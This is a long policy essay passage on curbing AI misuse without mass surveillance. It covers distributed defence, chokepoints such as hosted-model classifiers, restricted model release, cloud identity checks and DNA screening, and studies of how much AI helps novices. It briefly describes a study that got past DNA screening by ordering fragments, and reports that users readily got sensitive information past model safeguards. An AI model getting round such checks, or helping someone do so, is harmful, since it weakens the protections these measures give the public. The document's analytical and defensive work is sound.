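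A simple form of differential privacy uses coin tosses. Each device tosses a virtual coin. If it gets heads, it reports truthfully whether it has found the virus. If it gets tails, it tosses again and reports "yes" or "no" at random. When a share *p* of the devices have found the virus, the expected share of yeses is

0.25 + 0.5*p*

If 2,700 of 10,000 devices report yes, *p* is about 4 per cent. A single yes is weak evidence about the device's owner, since a quarter of the devices that have found nothing will also report yes. This method makes the estimate less precise. With 10,000 devices it is typically off by about one percentage point, but with 100 it is off by about nine, which is too imprecise to spot a rare disease early.

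All this suits sensors that detect hazards. The response to a virus in the air is ventilation and masks, no matter who breathed it out. But a sensor meant to catch someone building a weapon must eventually lead to that person. Publishing the list of suspicious behaviour would let citizens object to it, but attackers would also learn what to avoid.

### Resilience instead of restricted access

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar position from a less dramatic view of AI. The Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI with earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity and recommends *resilience*, which means acting in advance to make harm from sudden changes, such as the theft of a powerful model, less likely and less severe. They contrast this with *nonproliferation*, which uses licences, export controls or bans on open-weight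 models to limit who can obtain powerful AI.

Supporters of spreading defence expect nonproliferation to require more and more control. Many organisations already know how to build capable models, and the cost keeps falling. A government might begin by inspecting a few large data centres, but as training became cheaper it would have to watch many smaller ones. Someone with bad intentions could also ignore any licensing rules.

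Restricting tools also leaves fewer suppliers. This is a second route to power concentration, and it doesn't require surveillance. If thousands of services depend on one model, a flaw in it exposes all of them, much as worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Outside researchers lose the access they need to study safety. And if the model leaks, a society that relied on keeping it secret has few other defences.

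Narayanan and Kapoor also argue, on grounds of legitimacy, that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that forecasts of AI catastrophe are such beliefs. Funding better defences restricts nobody, so it is easier to justify to people who don't share those forecasts.

Early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and help for defenders make sense whatever AI turns out to be like. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that open models and greater competition are useful if AI is a normal technology, but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend pursuing both cautiously and being ready to change course. They also concede that the use of proprietary models may be easier to monitor.

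In 2025 they wrote that automated tools for finding software flaws tend to favour defenders, and that restricting such tools would be counterproductive unless the balance changed. In the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they are more worried. They allow that AI might upset the balance again, and name schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as places at real risk. They now accept that restricting the most advanced systems might help in the short run. But they think this would give defenders at most a few months to prepare, since open-weight models are not far behind, and that defenders should use that time to do so.

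The 2026 essay also sets out when government action becomes "extraordinary" and so needs stronger justification. Such action tends to respond to harms that haven't happened, restrict people who didn't cause them, and bypass the usual democratic process. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the American government once tried to limit encryption and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who released it. Court rulings and executive decisions later reversed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. By contrast, they note that terrorist attacks with dynamite helped bring about the growth of FBI surveillance.

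Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the position in November in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call advanced AI "transformative", favour a broad portfolio of defences, and write that resilience is the most neglected of these and "must become central". They are founding a research organisation, STABL, to study what slows AI's effects on society. The basic recommendation is therefore unchanged, though they are more willing to combine it with other measures.

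### Software and pathogens

Distributed defence is most likely to work in software, where a fix can be copied at almost no cost and can protect every computer that runs the program. When the internet made worms possible, firms paid people who reported flaws, improved browsers and operating systems, and issued patches faster. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that governments did not respond by restricting access to computers.

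They make a similar point about *fuzzers*, programs that bombard software with unusual inputs until something breaks. Fuzzers have long found flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone can download them. Defenders gained more from them than attackers did, partly because they had deeper access to their own systems. The change was still rough, and for a while 15-year-olds could knock major shopping sites and search engines offline.

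It is less certain that this pattern will continue. Idaho National Laboratory, an American government research centre, describes the contest between attackers and defenders as a treadmill that AI has sped up. It cites Anthropic's disclosure that Claude Mythos Preview, a model with restricted release, had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser. It concludes that there is a limit to how far defenders can stay ahead through digital skill alone. Where software controls machinery, physical safeguards can help, such as a valve that cannot open past a safe point whatever command the computer sends.

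Finding a flaw is also not enough, because a fix protects only the computers that have it, and a hospital may be unable to switch off old equipment to install it. If 95 per cent of 20,000 hospitals patch within a week, 1,000 remain open to attack. The same AI that found the flaw for the software company may help an attacker find those hospitals.

Biological attacks are harder to defend against. Amodei expects less of defence here because a pathogen spreads by itself, while people have to organise vaccines and treatment. *My techno-optimism* sets the goal of detecting a new disease and getting vaccines or other protection to people around the world within a month. That would be very fast, but if cases doubled every three days, 100 infections would still grow to about 100,000 in that month, and the disease would already be widespread when the vaccine arrived.

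The best reply is that some biological defences need no organising once they are in place. If clean indoor air slowed the doubling time from three days to ten, 100 infections would become about 800 in a month. Filters and ultraviolet lamps work without anyone identifying the pathogen or its carriers. Buterin compares them with the nineteenth-century water engineering that defeated cholera. The comparison is apt, though treating air protects people only in the places where it is done. A disease that spread by touch, or through crowded homes without filters, would get past much of the defence.

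In Buterin's 2042 story, air filtering has already reduced transmission, and 60 per cent of people put on a mask when their tester beeps and stay at home if they test positive. Together these measures end the outbreak. He doesn't say how well the filters work, but a rough calculation shows what they would have to achieve. Let *R* be the number of people each patient would infect without any defence, *f* the share of infections that clean air prevents, and *e* the share of the remaining infections that the precautions prevent among those who follow them. The outbreak shrinks if

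*R* × (1 − *f*) × (1 − 0.6*e*) < 1

| *R* without defences | Reduction needed from clean air if precautions always work | Reduction needed if they work half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17 per cent | 52 per cent |
| 5 | 50 per cent | 71 per cent |
| 10 | 75 per cent | 86 per cent |

Buterin's scenario is believable for a moderately infectious disease. For one as infectious as the disease in the last row, clean air would have to stop most infections nearly everywhere people meet. An engineered pathogen might well be that infectious, so the scenario is more reassuring about natural outbreaks than about attacks.

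Protective equipment is a useful second layer, because good masks work against many airborne diseases and people can store them in advance. Early detection can give everyone more time to put them on, and it can be done without identifying anyone. For example, a wastewater sample mixes material from thousands of households, so it can show that a virus has reached a town but not who has it. Finding and isolating each patient would still require personal information, although people who test positive at home can isolate on their own.

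Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the defences that work against existing bioterrorism, such as restricting dangerous materials and equipment, will work against bioterrorism with AI. The same kinds of defence may work, but the current amount may not be enough. A check that stops 99 of every 100 attempts is very likely to be enough if there is one attempt in a decade. If help from AI raised that to 100 attempts, about one would be expected to succeed.

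These defences would not save a city from Bostrom's "easy nukes", although the stronger infrastructure Buterin proposes would help the survivors. Distributed defence is a good response to computer attacks and a promising one to many pathogens, but there may be no defence against some imaginable weapons.

### Who pays for defences that nobody owns

Many of these defences are *public goods*, which benefit people whether or not they pay. Suppose a café owner can install air filters for £1,000. The filters would save the owner £300 in lost working days and spare customers and their families £3,000 worth of illness. The total benefit exceeds the cost, but the owner would lose £700 by buying them.

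Openness makes defence harder to fund. Buterin acknowledges that avoiding central points of control rules out many ordinary ways to make money. If a company publishes its vaccine recipe, for example, others can sell the vaccine for less. He notes that the leading projects in most of the fields he cares about, including vaccines, are still proprietary. His biological defence fund, Balvi, requires open-source work, but its money came from a large accidental windfall of the cryptocurrency Shiba Inu in 2021, which is not a source of funding that many public services could plan on.

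One method Buterin has supported is *quadratic funding*, in which people give to projects they like and a central pot adds more to those with many donors. In the simplest version, a project's total is the square of the sum of the square roots of its gifts, so a hundred gifts of £1 produce £10,000, while one gift of £100 produces £100. But he reports that the method quickly becomes a popularity contest, in which visible apps attract donors and the obscure software they depend on gets nothing.

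Under his newer proposal, *deep funding*, jurors compare two projects at a time and say which contributed more to a third. AI models fill in the comparisons the jurors haven't made, and the system favours the models that best match the jurors' answers. Deep funding might direct money to neglected work more accurately, but somebody still has to provide the money.

Private investors will pay for some defensive technology. An interview with Buterin by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours mentions a programme at the start-up incubator Entrepreneur First for companies that build it. Investors can make money from a security product that hospitals buy, but they have less reason to fund wastewater sampling in a poor country, whose early warnings would benefit the whole world.

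Buterin also suggests making companies legally liable for part of the damages if an AI hacks their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe, which would give them a reason to secure it. This could work well for a cloud provider, but it would be much harsher on a school or small hospital, which might not have the money to prevent the attack or pay for the damage.

That leaves governments, which paid for many of the sewers and waterworks that Buterin admires. Kapoor and Narayanan explain that American governments have done so little to build resilience because it requires legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, any of which can cause delay. Restricting a few AI companies takes a single executive decision, and it feels fair because the burden falls on the firms that created the risk. This suggests that in a crisis the money for distributed defence may come too late, and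 a frightened government will choose whatever it can order at once.

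## The case for monitoring a few chokepoints under outside checks

A government that wants quick results can monitor *chokepoints*, the steps that many attackers must go through and few organisations control, instead of watching everyone. For example, someone planning a biological attack may need advice from an AI model and DNA from a supplier, and a limited number of companies provide either. Airport security similarly checks everyone who boards a plane without tracking them after they leave the airport.

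Supporters of this approach would monitor only a few chokepoints and make those doing the monitoring answer to someone outside their own organisation. Amodei's January essay gives the fullest version of this case. His company, Anthropic, runs one of the chokepoints, so he knows how they work in practice but also has a commercial interest in the rules that govern them.

### Who might misuse AI for power

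Amodei thinks that large organisations using AI to seize power probably deserve more worry than small attackers do. He ranks the ones he fears, starting with the most serious:

1. The Chinese Communist Party. China is second only to the United States in AI, and the party already runs a high-tech surveillance state. He adds that Chinese people are the likeliest victims.
2. Democracies with advanced AI. They need it to defend themselves against autocracies, but they could turn it on their own citizens.
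3. Non-democratic countries with large data centres. Most of them can't build leading models, but they could seize the computers on their territory.
4. AI companies. They have the models, the expertise and daily contact with millions of users, but they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure.

Democracies rank so high because AI could remove a safeguard against repression, which used to require thousands of soldiers, police officers and clerks, some of whom might refuse. A handful of people could operate an AI system that does the same work.

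Companies rank last mainly because much of what they would have to do to seize power is illegal. But the law restrains them only if a government is willing to enforce it. Amodei warns that data centres now account for so much American economic growth that the interests of government and the big technology companies are becoming entangled. He also admits that it is awkward for the head of an AI company to judge AI companies, and a reader could reasonably rank them higher.

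### A line against mass surveillance

Amodei wants democracies to use AI for national defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He considers domestic mass surveillance entirely illegitimate, a position that later became part of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

He doesn't think the American constitution settles the matter. The Fourth Amendment protects people against unreasonable searches, but he believes it would probably let the government record every conversation in public places. In the past, nobody could have made much use of the recordings. Listening to 100,000 hours of a city's conversations each day, for example, would take 12,500 people working eight-hour shifts. AI could transcribe everything and work out the loyalties of most citizens. He would support new civil-liberties laws, or even a constitutional amendment, to close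 this gap.

The courts might be stricter than he expects. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant for a person's phone-location history, partly because a long record reveals much more than a single sighting. The same reasoning could apply to a complete record of what people say in the street. But nobody can rely on that until a court decides, so a new law would be safer.

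Amodei also admits that some of his remedies are in tension. Building AI carefully takes time, yet he wants democracies to stay ahead of autocracies. He also wants democratic intelligence agencies to have powerful AI, but a government could use the same tools to create a tyranny at home. His answer is to set limits and strengthen oversight, perhaps by branches of government other than the executive. This is weaker than a technical barrier, because an agency that can analyse a foreign country's phone calls has most of what it needs to analyse calls at home. Only the law, and people willing to enforce it, would stop it from doing so.

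Against small attackers, he prefers narrow rules that burden as few people as possible. He discusses hosted models and DNA suppliers in particular, and others have proposed checks on cloud computing. Each chokepoint shows the watcher something different:

| Chokepoint | Who watches | What they see | What they miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted AI model | The company that runs it | Requests, answers and account details | Use of other companies' models or open-weight ones |
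| Restricted release | The developer | Who applies and how they use the model | Attackers who get a similar model elsewhere |
| Cloud computing | The company that rents out the computers | The customer's identity and how much computing they use | Usually the work itself, and anything on private machines |
| DNA synthesis | The supplier and a screening service | The sequence and the customer | Dangerous organisms from other sources |

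### Misuse detection on hosted models

A company that hosts a model can check both users' requests and the model's answers, because both pass through its computers. Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but the training sometimes fails. In mid-2025 Anthropic therefore added classifiers, which sort text into categories, to detect and block answers that could help someone produce a biological weapon. Amodei reports that they have generally worked well, even against sophisticated attempts to defeat them.

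In some models, the classifiers account for close to 5 per cent of the cost of inference (running a trained model to answer requests). A company that removed them would keep the whole saving, while the public would bear most of the risk. Amodei fears a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does what is best for itself and everyone ends up worse off.

He noted in January 2026 that nothing required companies to keep their classifiers. The state laws he supported, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, are about transparency, and SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. The European Union's AI Act is binding. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes a code of practice that helps developers comply with the act. The code advises them to adopt safety measures before releasing a model, but signing it is voluntary.

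Even a good classifier has to allow or block a request with no information about what the user will do next. A question about how a virus spreads could come from a nurse or an attacker. Stricter blocking hinders more attackers but also gets in the way of more nurses.

It is also debatable whether this counts as watching only a few steps. Some AI companies have hundreds of millions of users, and people tell chatbots things they wouldn't tell a friend. The monitoring is narrow only because the classifier checks for one thing, whether an answer would help someone make a weapon. An airport scanner has a physical limit on what it can reveal, but a company that stores conversations can later decide to search them for something else, such as which employees are planning a strike.

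### Restricted release

A developer can also restrict a model to chosen organisations. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious software flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also received access. The aim was to repair flaws before attackers had similar tools.

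Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June the partners had found more than 10,000 severe flaws and the company was adding about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also had access.

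This was still a small group. Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Even if the true number were only 200,000, the project had reached about one in a thousand. That ratio somewhat understates the project's reach, because many partners maintain software that others depend on. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. A partner's repair can also protect organisations outside the project, such as hospitals, if they install it.

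Restricted release can only delay the spread of such capabilities, since Anthropic expected many rivals to have comparable models within six to 12 months. It also depends heavily on the developer's judgement. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for the general release of such a model. A week later it announced a version for general release, Claude Fable 5. The safeguards may have become good enough by then, but the public largely had to rely on the company's own assessment.

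The American government then used export-control law to order Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. By 12 June the company had switched off both models for all customers, according to Greenberg Traurig's guide *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. A company that can't tell which users are foreign has to block everyone or risk breaking such an order. The episode is evidence that a chokepoint gives power to the government as well as to the company, because an official can cut off many users by giving an order to one firm.

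In October, Anthropic replaced the single level of access for vetted security professionals with three tiers, and Glasswing members moved to one called Specialized Access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) opens the scheme to customers on paid plans. An earlier guide, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*, required vetted users to let the company retain their data. This is a reasonable safeguard because Anthropic can investigate misuse only if it has records. But a security firm that handles its clients' secrets may be reluctant to accept more monitoring in exchange for a better defensive tool. Companies set these terms themselves, subject to government orders like the one in June.

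### Identity checks for cloud computing

People who want to run a large model often rent computers from a cloud company, which could check who they are, as a bank does when someone opens an account. The check would be most useful for large projects, such as training an advanced model, because few customers need that much computing and few companies can supply it. It would do little about someone who runs a small model at home.

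In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who train very powerful models. In January 2025 President Trump rescinded the executive order behind the reporting requirement. By mid-2025 the department had not made the rule final, so companies did not have to comply with it. A rule limited to foreigners would miss attackers like Kaczynski and Ivins, who were both Americans.

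A name also reveals little about intent. It is most useful after something has gone wrong, when investigators want to know who rented the computers. The risk of being identified may deter ordinary criminals, but probably not someone willing to die in the attack.

### Screening DNA orders

Laboratories often buy synthetic DNA online. A supplier that screens its orders compares each sequence with known dangerous ones and, if it finds a match, checks whether the customer has a good reason to want it. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) calls synthetic DNA and RNA "an outstanding biotech governance chokepoint".

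Amodei cites a test in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing sequence from the 1918 influenza virus, which killed about 50 million people. Much of the problem was the law rather than the technology. In *Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening*, Edison, Toner and Esvelt (2026) explain that they ordered fragments, which were legal to sell because American rules covered only intact sequences. The buyer had no publications in molecular biology and gave the address of an office with no laboratory. Only one of the 36 suppliers asked for evidence of authorisation, and it asked because the test also included the toxin ricin, not because of the influenza.

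Several of the more careful suppliers said afterwards that they had recognised the sequences. They shipped the orders anyway, because delaying a legal one would have sent customers to less careful rivals. The test recorded only what suppliers shipped and what they asked, so it can't show how many others had noticed. It also left out Chinese suppliers, which have an estimated 40 per cent of the world market.

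Stronger laws seem to help. After France made it known that its rules covered some fragments, more suppliers to French researchers adopted screening tools, including some that had earlier turned down free ones. Edison and colleagues give no figures, but one would expect this if competition had been the obstacle.

American law changed after Amodei wrote. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a national screening policy, which NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* summarises (NTI is the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation). It works as follows:

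- Anyone who receives federal funding for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from approved suppliers.
- These suppliers must verify their customers and send orders to a screener that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested.
- Screeners report flagged orders to federal authorities such as the FBI.
- Buyers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

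The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It does not bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Amodei's disturbed loner is unlikely to be federally funded, so the policy will stop such a person only if suppliers choose to screen all customers. Many may, because running two systems is inconvenient, but a supplier with only private customers has little reason to screen.

Congress could extend the requirement. A Senate bill from Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would make screening mandatory for every supplier that sells to American customers, with audits and test orders, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. A House bill introduced on 31 August went to committee, according to Policy Soup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Any bill not passed by early January 2027 will lapse with the current Congress.

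The affected industries are asking for a law. The Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) presents an open letter signed by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, and by leaders of American DNA manufacturers. Hopkins's *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (2026) describes similar efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. She argues that American rules could spread without a treaty because foreign suppliers want American customers.

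Screening would leave gaps even if suppliers met the targets that Monrad and colleagues propose for 2030. They want more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the second figure applies only to suppliers that screen, about 72 per cent of all suppliers (0.8 × 0.9) would catch a dangerous order. They also want to keep attackers from learning which suppliers are lax.

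That secrecy conflicts with outside checks, because journalists and researchers couldn't name the lax suppliers either. The new American policy favours openness here. CITI Program, a provider of research training, explains in *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* that the government will publish a list of approved suppliers. Buyers need such a list to comply.

Screening also covers only one route to a dangerous organism. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a China Science Daily report by 王 (2026), the biosecurity researcher Gigi Gronvall considers screening necessary but only one of many tools. She would spend more on vaccines and on preparing hospitals, which would also help against natural outbreaks. This is a good argument for combining chokepoints with distributed defence, especially since screening can't protect anyone once an outbreak has begun.

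### Learning one answer and nothing else

Screening DNA orders raises a privacy problem, because a company's sequence may be a trade secret and a complete list of dangerous sequences could be useful to an attacker. Ideally, the supplier would find out whether an order was on the list without seeing the list, and the organisation that keeps the list would learn nothing about the order.

This is a case of *structured transparency*, in which a monitor learns the answer to one agreed question and nothing else. For example, a sniffer dog can show that a suitcase contains explosives without anyone seeing what else is inside. Bostrom used the term for the safeguards in his Panopticon. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020), by Andrew Trask, Emma Bluemke, Ben Garfinkel, Allan Dafoe and colleagues, developed the idea.

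Cryptography can do something similar for a DNA order. In this example with tiny numbers, both sides first turn each sequence into a number by a public rule. After every calculation, they keep only the remainder from dividing by 23.

1. One dangerous sequence has the number 6. The screening body chooses a secret power, 5, and calculates 6⁵ = 7,776, which leaves a remainder of 2. It puts 2 on the list that it gives to suppliers.
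2. A customer orders the dangerous sequence. The supplier chooses its own secret power, 3, and calculates 6³ = 216, which leaves 9. It sends the 9 to the screening body.
3. The screening body applies its secret power to the 9. It calculates 9⁵ = 59,049, which leaves 8, and sends back the 8.
4. The supplier cancels its own secret power, which in this arithmetic means raising 8 to the power of 15. The remainder is 2. That number is on the list, so the supplier holds the order for a closer look.

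A harmless sequence with the number 7 would come out as 17, which is not on the list. The supplier, acting as the monitor, learns whether the order matches, and the screening body sees only the disguised number 9. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody can find the secret powers by trying them all. SecureDNA, a free system that protects privacy, already exists, and Edison and colleagues recommend wider use of such tools.

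Hiding the sequences is only part of the job. Trask and colleagues set out five requirements, and most of them depend on more than clever arithmetic:

| Requirement | What it means for a DNA order |
|---|---|
| Input privacy | Neither side sees the other's sequences |
| Output privacy | The answer gives away little beyond itself |
| Input verification | The supplier submits the sequence it is really going to make |
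| Output verification | Others can confirm that the calculation was correct |
| Flow governance | Nobody can change the question or the list alone |

The last requirement matters most for power concentration. Because the list is secret, a supplier couldn't tell if an official had added a harmless sequence to follow one company's research. An independent inspector would have to check the list, with enough expertise to recognise an entry that didn't belong. Structured transparency can stop a monitor from learning too much, but it can't guarantee that everything on the list is dangerous.

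The American policy requires suppliers to keep records of screenings and customer interactions for at least eight years, according to CITI Program. After an attack, these records could help investigators far more than a simple yes-or-no answer would. But they also show who was working on what, which a rival company or a future government might want to know.

The method is harder to apply to a hosted model because the company has to process the conversation to respond to it. The company could still delete harmless conversations quickly and let outside auditors confirm that its classifiers screen only for the dangers on an agreed list.

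### Who controls access

A few chokepoints are easier to supervise than cameras worn by everyone, but each chokepoint gives its owner power. Selective access has created "a new power center in cybersecurity", according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), because AI companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools. If two security firms compete for the same customers and only one has access to the strongest model, the other may lose business even if its staff are better.

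Anthropic had good reason to choose large partners first, since their software reaches so many people, but this meant that companies that were already powerful got the new tool earliest. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best place for this kind of work, but in October security teams were still applying to Anthropic itself for access. An independent body could publish its criteria and hear appeals from rejected applicants.

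Mandatory rules can also favour large firms. A screening system that cost $200,000 a year would take 0.2 per cent of revenue from a supplier with annual sales of $100 million, but 10 per cent from one with sales of $2 million. Free screening tools would reduce the difference. Hopkins also warns of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it. An industry's support for a law is therefore a reason to read the details carefully, although careful suppliers have a legitimate reason to support this one, since they lose orders to less careful competitors.

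DNA screening has the most developed outside check, because NIST will test screeners and suppliers instead of trusting their own reports. But NIST's duties depend on available funding, and a future president could revise the whole policy. Amodei wants AI companies to face closer scrutiny too, and suggests that they publicly promise not to build private stocks of military hardware or use their products for propaganda. A public promise makes a breach more embarrassing, but only if an outside body can detect it.

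### Models that nobody can monitor

Open-weight models are the most serious problem for this approach, because their developers can't monitor or withdraw downloaded copies. Özcan and colleagues add that licence terms are hard to enforce, citing allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes even though the licence forbade it. The European code of practice acknowledges that monitoring is difficult after release, and encourages developers to concentrate on safeguards and clear documentation beforehand.

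Özcan and colleagues propose that developers release weights only after showing that they can control the risks, with more openness for safer models. This would keep most open models available, including small ones useful to researchers. But it requires common standards. At present, one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release, so everyone else's monitoring is effective only until the least cautious capable developer publishes such a model.

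A person who gets biological advice from an open-weight model may still need to order DNA, and the supplier can screen that order whatever model gave the advice. Amodei describes DNA screening as a complement to AI safeguards, not a substitute, but for open-weight models it may be one of the few checks left. Someone who uses such a model to attack a computer network, however, needs no comparable material from a supplier. If they run the model on their own hardware, no AI or cloud company can notice, and the target has to rely on the security patches it has already installed.

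## How far and how fast harmful AI capability spreads

All three remedies respond to the claim that AI makes small actors more dangerous, which still needs testing. Biological and computer attacks need separate tests because someone making a biological weapon has to handle living material, however good the AI's advice, while someone attacking a network can hand much of the work to the AI.

### Beginners in a laboratory

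Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, ran the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners with the relevant laboratory skills. In the trial, 153 people, mostly undergraduates, spent eight weeks in summer 2025 in a fully equipped laboratory (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, so blocked answers could not hide any benefit from using them.

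The participants tried five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless type of virus used in gene therapy. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks, but they received a goal for each one and a list of supplies, some of them irrelevant. They could try as often as they liked. The assessors did not know who had used AI.

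| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 6.6 per cent (5 of 76) | 5.2 per cent (4 of 77) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 55.3 per cent | 68.8 per cent |
| Succeeded at growing cells, among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions | 62.5 per cent | 79.7 per cent |

On the main measure, the AI group had one fewer success than the other group, a difference that chance easily explains. But with so few successes, chance could also have hidden a real benefit. If AI had doubled the completion rate, with about five successes expected without AI and ten with it, a trial of this size would have failed to detect the effect more than half the time.

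Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results from all five tasks, in an analysis they added after the planned ones. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.4, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 10 in 100 beginners would succeed with the internet alone, the best guess is that 14 would succeed with AI, but the number could plausibly be as low as 7 or as high as 26. The interval includes the doubling that Amodei reported from Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025, but not the tripling.

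AI users tended to get further before they failed. They were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and they successfully grew cells about six days sooner. An attacker with a year to work might turn that head start into a finished product, although people without AI would also keep improving.

The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells but were much worse at designing DNA. AI users ordered materials sooner, but they were no more likely to order the right ones because the models often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong supplies. Participants with and without AI both named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, AI users came to find AI less helpful, while people without it grew more convinced that it would have helped them.

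In the internet-only group, about one beginner in 15 completed the core work without AI. But these beginners had a laboratory and free supplies, and could work openly. An attacker would have to arrange the laboratory and supplies in secret, then work with a dangerous organism.

### Beginners at a computer

A study from the same month gives a very different impression. Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing models, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested beginners on biology problems that can be worked on at a desk. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87).

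Of the 57 participants, ten came from subjects such as English and philosophy, and each alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, and most did a single long task, either with or without AI. They could spend up to 13 hours on the hardest problems.

Zhang and colleagues had experts' scores for four of the eight sets of problems, and beginners with AI beat the experts on three of them. The experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so this doesn't mean that a beginner with AI is as good as a virologist. Some of the models scored higher on their own than the beginners did with AI, which suggests that the participants were not getting the best out of them. Nearly 90 per cent of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

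Answering a question about an experiment is easier than doing the experiment, but this explains only part of the difference between the two studies. Suppose 20 per cent of beginners find the right plan and a tenth of those can carry it out, so that 2 in 100 succeed. If AI raised the share with the right plan to 80 per cent, 8 in 100 would succeed. The increase would be fourfold whatever fraction could carry out the plan, provided AI didn't change that fraction.

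The laboratory trial suggests two ways AI's advantage can shrink. First, people with eight weeks and unlimited attempts can often find a decent plan without AI. If the share who did so rose to 60 per cent, 6 in 100 would succeed, and AI's advantage would fall from 4 times to 1.3 times. Second, the models' plans were often wrong for the hardest design work, where people most needed them.

Participants in the desk study knew whether they were using AI, which may have affected how hard they tried, and a few found some of the questions online. Despite these weaknesses, the study is good evidence that AI helps beginners with the parts of biology that need only reading and reasoning. The laboratory trial is more relevant to whether someone working alone could make anything. Neither study tested trained biologists, who already have the practical skills and might gain more from help with design.

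Both studies used models from 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. A better model would give wrong DNA sequences less often. Hong and colleagues' result is therefore evidence against a large benefit from mid-2025 models, but we can't infer from it how much current models would help.

### How far open-weight models trail

Computer attacks need no laboratory skills, so a test of the model alone comes closer to measuring the threat. A small actor without access to restricted models will depend mostly on what anyone can download. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measured in July 2026 how far such models were behind. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes three steps:

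1. Give open-weight and closed models the same 70 short tasks. The easiest suit a data analyst with no security training, and the hardest usually call for ten years' experience.
2. Put the same models into simulated company networks, where they have to carry out a long attack unaided. One network has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.
3. Match each open-weight model with a closed model that did about as well, and count the months between their release dates.

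The best open-weight model was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. It matched closed models from February on the short tasks and one from November 2025 on the simulated networks. AISI concluded that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar result with different tests in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). It rates the model's cyber skills level with those of a closed model from February, and its general ability, which includes mathematics and science, level with that of a model from December 2025.

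Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects estimates the research group has made over a longer period. By its general index, open-weight models trailed by an average of four months in the first part of 2026, which Epoch AI compares to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

| Source | Published | Ability | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 |
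| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Cyber | About 4 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General | About 6 |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 |

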